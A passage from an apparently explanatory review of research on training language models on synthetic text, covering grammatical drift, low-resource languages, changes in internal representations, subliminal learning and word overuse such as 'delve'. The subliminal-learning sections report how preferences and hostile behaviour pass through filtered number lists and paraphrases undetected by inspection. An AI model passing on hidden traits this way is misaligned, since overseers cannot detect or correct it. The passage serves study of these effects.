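In the largest model, deep features hardly changed on average, while surface markers became more common. The subjunctive is the only feature at depth 3. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, parentheses rose by 723%, apparently because the model had begun to imitate forum posts, and question marks rose by 44%. Even in GPT-2, some of the losses partly reversed. Passives fell to 33% of their original frequency in the fourth generation but recovered to 45% in the tenth.

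The depth labels are a further weakness. Seven of the 17 features are punctuation marks, which are poor evidence of grammar. A question mark can follow a full question or the single word "Really", and parentheses may contain only a date. Liu used a parser to identify two of the depth-2 features, relative and adverbial clauses. These fell by an average of 13% in GPT-2, compared with 47% for all depth-2 features. Irregular past tense also has a depth of 2, because irregular verbs often occurred in embedded clauses in Liu's sample, but "she sang" has the same structure as "she danced". The pooled result held when Liu moved this feature to depth 1.

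Exclamation marks are the clearest exception, with a depth of 0 and the steepest fall. Liu argues that they were too rare for the reinforcing loop to start. However, hedges were almost as rare in GPT-2's output, at 1.16 per 1,000 tokens compared with 1.03 for exclamation marks, and they became 44% more common. A threshold between these two figures looks chosen to fit the result. Genre is a more plausible explanation, because all 32 of Liu's prompts were the beginnings of plain statements and the output drifted towards essays, which contain few exclamations or questions. Genre does not account for the whole pattern, since leaving out exclamation and question marks raised the pooled correlation slightly, to 0.57.

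The proposed mechanism also has a problem. If deep structures were hard for the model to produce, they should be scarce when it always picks the most likely token. But GPT-2 produced more than twice as many passives with this method as with random sampling (13.2 per 1,000 tokens compared with 5.6).

However, Liu's comparison is not a fair test of the effect of rarity, because none of the 17 features is rare enough to disappear by chance. Each generation's training text contained 768,000 tokens, so even exclamation marks occurred about 800 times at first. Chance would change such a count by roughly 4% per generation, or about 11% over ten generations. That is too little to explain a fall of 99%, but chance can easily remove a word that occurs only once or twice.

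Sampling settings can also make rare expressions rarer, apart from any losses due to chance. When a model chooses between two expressions, a temperature of 0.8, which Dongxin Guo and colleagues used, lowers a 1% probability to 0.3% but a 40% probability only to 38%. Lower temperatures sped up the losses in their experiments, but temperature was not the only cause, because the share of verb forms that were regular still rose from 62% to 81% at a temperature of 1.

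*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) offers indirect evidence that rare features are more likely to disappear. It compared loops that began with human text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia, and found that text with a more varied vocabulary degraded more. Such text usually contains more rare words, but it also differs in other ways.

The two studies of 2026 contradict each other most directly on passives. In Dongxin Guo and colleagues' experiment, passives were among the most durable constructions and lasted until the ninth generation. In Liu's GPT-2 series, they were half as frequent by the second generation. Training design probably explains much of this difference. Dongxin Guo and colleagues started every generation from a base model that had learned passives from an enormous amount of human text, whereas passives in Liu's series had to survive ten successive rounds of training.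 Liu also searched for a form of "be" followed by a word ending in "-ed", a method that finds "was opened" but misses "was written" and caught about 31% of passives.

No one has yet run both designs with the same models, features and parser. So far, the evidence that rarity predicts which individual words and constructions disappear is stronger than the evidence for depth. Depth may also help predict this, but Liu's results are also consistent with models drifting towards one genre and its common phrases.

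### Low-resource languages and dialects

If rare language disappears first, languages and dialects with little text should lose the most. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) applies this reasoning to dialects, whose distinctive words and constructions are often the low-probability ones that collapse removes. Vanmassenhove, in *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), makes a similar argument about many languages, focusing on translation technology, and expects them to lose grammatical features as well as words. Both papers infer the danger from experiments on other kinds of text.

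The direct measurements cover only one round of training. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared classifiers trained on human examples with classifiers trained on synthetic ones. Even with the best way of generating examples, the classifiers trained on synthetic text performed on average 3.1% worse in German, 5.8% worse in English and 11.5% worse in Welsh, the smallest of these languages.

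Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, tested synthetic data for five regional dialects of Korean. A language model wrote sentences in standard Korean, and a rule-based program inserted dialect words. Han calculated what share of the improvement from real dialect data a model could get from the synthetic data instead. The best version of the synthetic data achieved 91% of that improvement for identifying a speaker's region, 72% for writing in dialect and 64% for understanding dialect, although it had about three times as many examples as the real data.

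Counting regional words in the same output gave a score of 119% for matching the right region, higher than for real dialect, but the word list contained only words that the program could insert. When Han removed a fifth of the dialect words from the program's rules, the model hardly learned to use them, and its score for dialect use on those words fell from 92% to 8%. Scores that did not depend on the word list stayed about the same. A dialect word missing from the synthetic text can therefore disappear from a student model's writing in a single round of training, with little effect on broader tests. Han treats this as a separate problem from recursive collapse.

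According to Jarvis and colleagues, the synthetic share of online text might grow faster in smaller languages because the amount of human text depends on a community's resources, while almost anyone can generate text cheaply. If two languages with 100 million and 10 million words of human text each gain 100 million words of synthetic text, the synthetic share becomes 50% in the larger language and 91% in the smaller one. Publishing synthetic text keeps a community's language visible in training data but lowers the share written by humans.

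Web data do not yet show this pattern, since Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on non-English pages than on English ones. Older machine-translated text in some low-resource languages is better evidence for the concern.

Jarvis and colleagues' own measurement is preliminary. They used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages before and after mixing in generated sentences. The distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap, with the largest shifts in Swedish and Polish. Neither language is short of text, and model-written sentences are usually easier for a model to predict. The result illustrates the proposed mechanism but does not show a language losing words over generations of training.

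They also consider reasons for optimism. Users normally tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so it may not drift towards English as a model without instructions would. Regularisation can also make a language easier to learn, provided speakers keep reintroducing what has disappeared.

Grammar may also affect which features a language loses. Jarvis and colleagues single out agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Swahili, which build long words from many parts and so have many rare word forms. Dongxin Guo and colleagues' Turkish experiment is a first test of this, and regular forms increased about as much as in English. But the experiment covered only word endings, and Turkish has plenty of text.

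The smallest languages may have very little human text to preserve. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) covers three such varieties, including Kalamang, an endangered language of Indonesia, and Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland. For each variety, the researchers took about 1,300 sentences from a grammar book, set aside 500 for testing, and used the remaining 800 or so to generate synthetic text. Keeping all 800 in every later training set would preserve the constructions they contain, but text generated from them could not reliably supply a construction that the grammar book left out.

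## What changes inside a model trained on another model's text?

Changes in grammar and vocabulary show that a model writes differently, but they do not prove that it encodes language differently. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. These numbers, called activations, are the model's internal representations. A last step turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token. If training on synthetic text only raised the score for "however" in that last step, the model would write "however" more often while its representations of a given text stayed the same. A lower temperature setting makes the output more monotonous without changing the model.

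A model can also change internally without changing what it writes. For example, if one layer began to encode its information differently and the next layer adjusted to match, the model's text would stay the same.

A model's behaviour gives some information about its internal representations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tested eight models with two kinds of word test based on 5,000 nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. The models' answers matched their internal representations much better when they chose between given words than when they produced their own word associations. Much of the structure was common to all the models, so a good match reveals less about any one model than it seems to.

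### Ways to measure a change in representations

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a set of representations uses. An analyst records a model's activations for many sentences and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. If direction *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the total variance, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

If four directions each account for 25% of the variance in a model's representations, the effective rank is 4. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% it is about 2.6, and with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% it is about 1.2. Some researchers calculate the shares from singular values instead of variances. A fall in effective rank over several generations would suggest that the models were representing different sentences in more similar ways.

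Monotonous text produces a low effective rank even in a healthy model, so a fair comparison uses the same sentences for every generation. Dongxin Guo and colleagues also reported effective ranks in their study of iterated learning, but they calculated them from the text that each generation wrote. Those figures describe the variety of the text and are not evidence about the models' hidden states.

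A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the passive. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. If a probe trained on an older model fails on a newer one, the newer model may have lost the information or may only encode it differently.

Comparing two models' activations number by number is usually meaningless, because each model arranges them differently. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem. For each model, the analyst makes a table of how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are, then correlates the two tables. If both models represent "judge" as closer to "lawyer" than to "banana", their tables agree on that point even if their activations have nothing in common. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis,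 2026) applies this method to small models.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Google's Gemma-2-9B with the version that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The two models produced similar activations for web text, but their activations for instructions differed in the later layers. A test that used only web text could therefore miss a change caused by fine-tuning.

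Researchers who already suspect a particular trait can look for movement along a direction linked to it. To find that direction in the space of activations, they average a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love owls" and subtract one average from the other. After a student model has trained on synthetic text, they calculate how its average activations have shifted and compare that shift with the trait direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

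Any of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to synthetic text. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages in which each input had exactly one correct answer. In the simplest language, inputs described coloured shapes. Early in training, the models represented red circles and red squares as similar. With enough training, the larger models moved towards representing every category as equally far from every other. This is called neural collapse and is unrelated to model collapse. A study of synthetic text therefore needs a comparison model trained for just as long on human text.

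### Five generations inside two small models

There is little direct evidence from hidden states. The best comes from *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which followed two models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), through five generations. In each generation, the latest model generated a synthetic corpus and then continued training on it, with no human text. A control model started from the same parameters and trained for the same number of steps on the same amount of text, but always on a fresh portion of a human-written collection.

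Both models became worse at predicting human text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times. The control was necessary because Pythia's perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 even when it trained on human text.

Gupte and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the models' internal representations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations and describes each new pattern of activations as a combination of a few features. Many of these features correspond to concepts that people can recognise. The researchers trained autoencoders on the original models and applied them unchanged to every later generation. If the original dictionary describes a later model's activations poorly, the later model's representations have changed.

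The old dictionaries fitted Pythia worse with every generation, and always worse than they fitted the control. This happened with three autoencoder designs and with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. In Gemma, representations hardly changed in layer 5, changed moderately in layer 12 and changed a lot in layer 19. The researchers suggest that early layers mostly encode properties of individual tokens, which synthetic text preserves, while later layers encode meaning in context. They did not test this explanation.

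When they trained the old dictionaries a little further on each new generation, most of the mismatch disappeared. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose activations vary in two directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and a summary keeps only the first. It loses 1 unit of variance out of 10. If the whole pattern turns by 30 degrees, the old summary loses

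9 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 3

units, but a summary adjusted to the new direction again loses only 1. The extra 2 units are the cost of using an outdated summary, and the representations are just as rich as before. The effective rank is also the same before and after the turn, about 1.4, so it would not register this change.

Even after the dictionaries were adjusted, Gupte and colleagues found that Pythia probes limited to the one, two or five most informative features performed worse than in the control. Probes that could use all the features showed little or no loss, so the information was still there but spread over more features.

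A rotation can also produce this effect. Suppose one feature holds a signal of +1 or −1 and another holds unrelated noise of the same strength. After a 45-degree rotation, each feature is an equal mixture of the two, so a probe that reads only one feature has a correlation of about 0.71 with the signal. A probe that reads both features can still recover the signal exactly.

Gemma did not show a lasting loss of this kind. Adjusting the dictionary largely restored the results of the small probes, and switching off individual features gave mixed results in both models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated training on synthetic text moves internal representations further than training on human text does, but much weaker evidence that information disappears. It did not test whether the models still represented rare words or constructions.

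The researchers ran each series only once, so some of the difference between the two models may be due to chance. They also used replacement, the harshest kind of loop. As they acknowledge, earlier work on recursive training mostly measured output, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for loops with accumulation or for large models pretrained mainly on synthetic corpora.

### Numbers that carry a preference

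Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) first demonstrated subliminal learning in the owl experiment mentioned earlier, published in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They used a system prompt, an instruction placed before a conversation, to tell OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and think about them all the time. They then asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers, removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and kept 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these examples for ten passes, without ever giving it the system prompt.

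The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways and sampled 200 answers to each question. The student named owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. The main experiment also tested four other animals and five trees, and in each case the student shifted towards the teacher's choice. Students of a teacher with no system prompt showed no comparable shift.

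Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. Earlier research had found that this training makes models hostile in unrelated conversations. The researchers then had this teacher model write number sequences, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest gave hostile or otherwise harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did so, and students of two harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

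The result was similar when the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter removed the 56% of the hostile teacher's solutions that were wrong or seemed harmful. The student still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, and some endorsed murder or the elimination of humanity.

Hidden references to the trait probably don't explain the transfer. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Showing a model the examples in its prompt, without training it on them, did not transfer the trait. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, so the signal depended partly on their order.

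Subliminal learning is less reliable in models whose weights are public. Cloud and colleagues found large effects in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for a few animals, including cats and penguins, but weak or negative effects for most. They also found that accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, by four percentage points, in the student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred eagles.

### Why the starting model matters

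Tests of several OpenAI models showed the need for a shared starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share a starting point according to an OpenAI developer, transmitted preferences to each other. GPT-4.1 mini and nano started from different parameters, and their numbers did not reliably affect the other models. If the numbers had an ordinary meaning connected with owls, any capable model should have been able to learn it.

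Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the starting model has parameters *θ*, and training the teacher changes them by *εd*, where *d* is a direction and *ε* is a small number. On an unrelated input, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about *εJd*, where *J* is a matrix of how strongly each parameter affects each output.

A student that also starts at *θ* now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Apart from positive constants, that step is

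*J*ᵀ*Jd*.

How far the student moves in the teacher's direction depends on the product of this step with *d*, which is

*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|².

The product is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, but not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the product is positive, a small enough step also improves the student on the task the teacher was trained on. The full proof also covers the usual measure of error for language models.

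Training one model to imitate another on one subject can also change its scores on a different subject. Suppose a teacher and a student each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, which start at 0. Each model's score for owls is *a* + *b*, and its score for a certain number is *a*. Training raises both of the teacher's parameters to 0.1, so its owl score is 0.2 and its number score is 0.1. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's number score, which raises its *a* to 0.1. This also raises its owl score to 0.1, half the teacher's, although none of its training examples concerned owls. In a different model, the parameters that affect the number score might not affect the owl score.

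If the student starts from different parameters, the largest part of its first step is mostly unrelated to the trait and mainly makes the student more like the teacher was before it acquired the trait.

The theorem covers one small training step and assumes that the student sees the teacher's complete output probabilities, whereas the experiments trained students over many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also gives no minimum size for the effect. It concerns teachers that acquired their trait through training, so it does not directly cover the main owl experiment, in which teacher and student had identical parameters and only the system prompt differed. Cloud and colleagues did obtain the same effect with fine-tuned teachers.

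They also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with extra outputs that did not stand for any digit. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits with high accuracy if it had started from the same parameters as the teacher. A student that started from different parameters could acquire some of the ability if it first learned to imitate the teacher as it was before training. In one version with only three extra outputs, this student's accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing. Shared starting parameters may therefore not be strictly necessary if two models behave similarly enough.

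### Faithful paraphrases

Paraphrases are common in training data, unlike lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes work. A system prompt told the teacher to love a particular animal. Another model scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. They fine-tuned students on 10,000 of these and compared them with students of a teacher without the system prompt.

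In a second experiment, the teacher had to paraphrase insults to its favourite animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often students chose the animal.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insults to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
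| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The insults did not weaken the transfer. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults chose dolphins about as often as the original model did, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the increase.

The effect was strong for only two of five animals, and the researchers tested a single model, which served as both teacher and student. Language models checked the paraphrases, but no people rated their faithfulness. A second check found softened or reversed insults in at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, probably too few to explain the result. The experiment matters for rephrased corpora because wording alone was enough to transmit a preference.

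### Drift along a trait direction

One explanation of subliminal learning is that the student's activations gradually shift in the same direction that the system prompt shifted the teacher's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, calculated both directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's during training, while students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

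They then tested whether these directions cause the transfer. Using the student's direction as a steering vector, which means adding it to the original model's activations while the model runs, made that model express the preference without any training. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. When they removed the trait direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait.

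This account also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. Students tended to acquire a stronger preference for an animal when its direction had a stronger effect on the original Qwen model. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the direction had no effect, and students did not acquire the preference.

The signal in each training example can be extremely small. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure it as a preference gap:

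gap = ln *P*(text | trait prompt) − average of ln *P*(text | neutral prompt).

The gap is positive when a text is more likely with the trait prompt than without it. Individual texts can have negative gaps, but the average over a teacher's own output cannot be negative. Suppose the teacher repeatedly chooses between two numbers. With a neutral prompt it picks each half the time, and with the owl prompt it picks the first 55% of the time. The average gap is

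0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.005.

One choice provides almost no evidence about the prompt, but over 100,000 independent choices the total gap is about 500, which is overwhelming evidence. A reader inspecting examples one at a time could not see this gap.

Liu and colleagues found that a single example's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step moved the student along the trait direction. When they sorted examples into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with the total movement. The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable, because averaging removes much of the noise, but they fit the idea that many weak signals accumulate. The gap predicted behaviour better in Qwen than in Llama.

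The researchers also penalized the student during training for moving too far along the trait direction. This reduced the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, which is evidence that the drift helps cause the behaviour.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared teachers given a system prompt with teachers given a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of the prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as well but showed no such match, which seems to contradict Blank and colleagues.

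Part of the conflict may come from how the two teams defined the trait direction. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the trait prompt while the model was about to write numbers. Hadley and Gultepe used the activations that followed a request such as "Tell me about cats", minus the average for 55 animals. A prompt that says "You love cats" may shift the model in a different direction from this one. But the difference in definition does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers. The teams also used different models.

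Hadley and Gultepe's other main result helps explain why the starting model matters. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the preference. This suggests that accidental connections in a particular network link the trait to the numbers, and that a network with different accidental connections cannot pick up the trait from them.

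The student's new preference may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 tests, another trait, usually a related one, gained more than the teacher's own. Someone who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the transfer.

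### The LoRA objection

These studies of internal directions mostly rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of parameters *W*₀, the new table is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are narrow tables, *r* is the rank and *α* sets the strength of the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so it can change the model in only a few directions at once. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter.

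Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this restriction produces the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples from each teacher and found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at high ranks. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Adopting the teacher's preference may be the easiest way for a model restricted to a few directions to imitate the numbers, whereas a less restricted model can learn the number patterns without adopting the preference.

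They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. The table shows how often a student model named wolves after being trained with Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The original model named them 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
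| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT ..." | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

When tested with the ChatGPT prompt, students named wolves about as often whether they had trained with Qwen's default prompt or with none, so those figures probably reflect the test prompt rather than subliminal learning. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt produced most of the effect, so the student had associated the preference with a particular context.

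Blank and colleagues support part of the objection, since they too found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA). But Cloud and colleagues obtained their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA was responsible. Their digit-recognition experiment did not use LoRA, although the student in it was trained on the teacher's exact output values.

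Later experiments with the same Qwen model contradict the claim that the effect requires LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, at every rank. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, 10,000 examples were enough to transmit a preference even at very low ranks. High ranks needed more data, and with 250,000 examples the effect appeared at every rank tested. It also appeared under full fine-tuning and grew stronger as the number of examples rose towards a million. Forty passes through 10,000 examples were less effective than two passes through 25,800.

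LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning possible with much less data, but it is not the cause. These later experiments did not test the dependence on matching prompts, so they leave that part of the objection unanswered. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) also demonstrates transfer with seven kinds of task besides numbers and paraphrases.

### From fine-tuning to web-scale corpora

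These results apply most directly when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. The versions share a starting point, the data may come from a single teacher, and the company may use the same system prompt in training and in its product. Loops in which a model writes its own exercises, like the one Luo and colleagues studied, meet the first two conditions. Luo and colleagues checked the answers for mistakes, but this would not necessarily remove a hidden trait, since correct math solutions transmitted one in the *Nature* experiment.

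A new base model pretrained on the web normally starts from random parameters, so it does not share a starting point with any of the models whose text it is trained on. For example, the rephrased part of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano corpus came from a Qwen model. The paraphrase experiment tested only a model trained on its own text, and Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models than within one.

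Some transfer between model families does occur. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass on positive sentiment about New York City, Catholicism and Stalin, among other subjects. However, as Gisler and colleagues point out, that text still contained associations with the subject after filtering, so the student models may have learned from its content in the ordinary way.

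Mixing should weaken a hidden signal, but a large corpus can partly make up for this. In the two-number example, suppose that only 1% of the choices come from the owl-loving teacher and the rest are neutral. The first number then appears 50.05% of the time, and the average gap is about 10,000 times smaller. A corpus would need a billion of these mixed choices to contain as much evidence as 100,000 from the teacher alone. Web-scale corpora are large enough for that, but this calculation covers only the evidence in the text. In practice, other models' text would add its own patterns, and a student with a different starting point might learn the altered frequencies without acquiring the preference.

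None of the language-model experiments on subliminal learning described here pretrained a student from scratch on a mix of human and synthetic text. Gupte and colleagues' measurements of representations don't cover that case either, because their training data included no human text after the first generation. The evidence is therefore good for fine-tuning within a family of models, but still mostly theoretical for pretraining on web text.

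## Where do a model's favourite words come from?

In early 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often and that the word was spreading through scientific papers. This habit is a good one to trace because there is plenty of text from before chatbots to compare with, but researchers have only partly explained it.

### Twenty-one words in scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that chatbots had probably made more common in scientific writing. They counted the words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, and found that about 7,300 had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the largest increases, they set aside words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words without one.

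A sudden rise in a word's use does not prove that a chatbot caused it. "Mash" became ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known for overusing it. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals. The table gives occurrences per million words for four of them and includes results from a later test with a newer model.

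| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60 | 1,049 |
| surpassing | 1.4 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 17.6 |

"Delves" became 68 times as common in four years. But ChatGPT-3.5 can't account for all the increases. If it had written every abstract in 2024 the way it did in this test, "surpassing" would have occurred about 5 times per million words, half the actual rate. Other models, other prompts or changes in scientists' own writing must have contributed. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release.

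### Training text, architecture and algorithms

There is strong evidence that ChatGPT uses its favourite words more often than its training text did. OpenAI has not published that text, so Juzek and Ward used PubMed, preprint abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news as substitutes. "Delves" occurred at most 3.2 times per million words in any of them, compared with 183 in ChatGPT's abstracts.

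The researchers draw the same conclusion about all 21 words, but their figures don't support it for "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing". Each of these was more common in at least one of the human collections than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

To examine architecture and algorithms, the researchers compared two versions of Llama 2 with the same architecture. Meta had only pretrained the base version, but had also fine-tuned the chat version and trained it on human feedback. They measured how uncertain each version was about the next word in human abstracts and in ChatGPT's rewrites. The base version was almost equally uncertain about both (1.62 and 1.63). The chat version was less uncertain about ChatGPT's text (0.89, compared with 1.05 for human text).

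The two models share an architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference, and the later training is a more likely cause. However, the scores cover whole abstracts, so they may reflect the chat version's familiarity with other features of chatbot prose. The contrast was also weaker in Llama 3.1, whose base version was already slightly less uncertain about ChatGPT's text.

Juzek and Ward found no evidence that training text, architecture or choice of algorithm causes models to favour certain words, but they did not rule these factors out and suspect that some contribute. They also did not directly test the effect of the sample conversations used in fine-tuning, or whether asking for scientific prose brings out these words. Sampling settings seem to matter little. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7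 barely changed which words GPT-4.1-mini favoured.

Human feedback remained the leading explanation, but a first experiment was inconclusive. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the focal words. The participants showed no significant preference overall and tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Some may by then have associated the word with chatbots.

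### Base models and preference training

The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, though the 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences. Of 32 words that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned model's text.

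The researchers then tested whether people prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, with many of the words in one abstract and few in the other, and recruited 400 participants, about 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After they excluded careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

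Even a slight preference can have a large effect on a model. For Llama 3, Meta used a form of preference alignment called direct preference optimisation. If a share *p* of raters prefer one response to another, this training ideally multiplies the odds of the model choosing the preferred response by

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*),

where *β* controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, a preference of 52.4% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. A preference of 58% multiplies them by about 25, which is close to the increase for "underscore". The formula is an idealisation, and the abstracts in the experiment differed in many words at once, but it shows how a bias that few raters would notice could become an obvious habit.

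"Nuanced" fits this explanation less well. It had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the abstract with more of the words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced". They may have learned to distrust the word since Meta collected its feedback, or another part of the training may have made it common. The tuned model had also gone through instruction tuning, so comparing it with the base model cannot isolate the effect of human preferences. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse, but comparing copies saved before and after the preference stage would give much better evidence.

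Later training can also remove a habit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none. The base version of one Llama model used four in 8,186 words, while its tuned version again used none. Eight human essays averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a high rate is weak evidence that a chatbot wrote a particular text.

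Freeburg suggests that the habit of using em dashes began with markdown, a way of formatting text with hyphens and other symbols, and that later training strengthened or suppressed it. Freeburg acknowledges that this theory is hard to test because it can explain both high and low rates. No base versions of the OpenAI or Anthropic models are public, so outsiders can't check whether later training increased their use of em dashes.

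There is less evidence on broader features of style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the feedback explanation from single words to the "not X but Y" construction, but acknowledges that it infers this without comparing base and tuned models. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight such pairs. Tuning increased similarity in meaning in all eight but similarity in vocabulary in only four, so its effect on word choice varies between models.

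### How OpenAI traced its goblins

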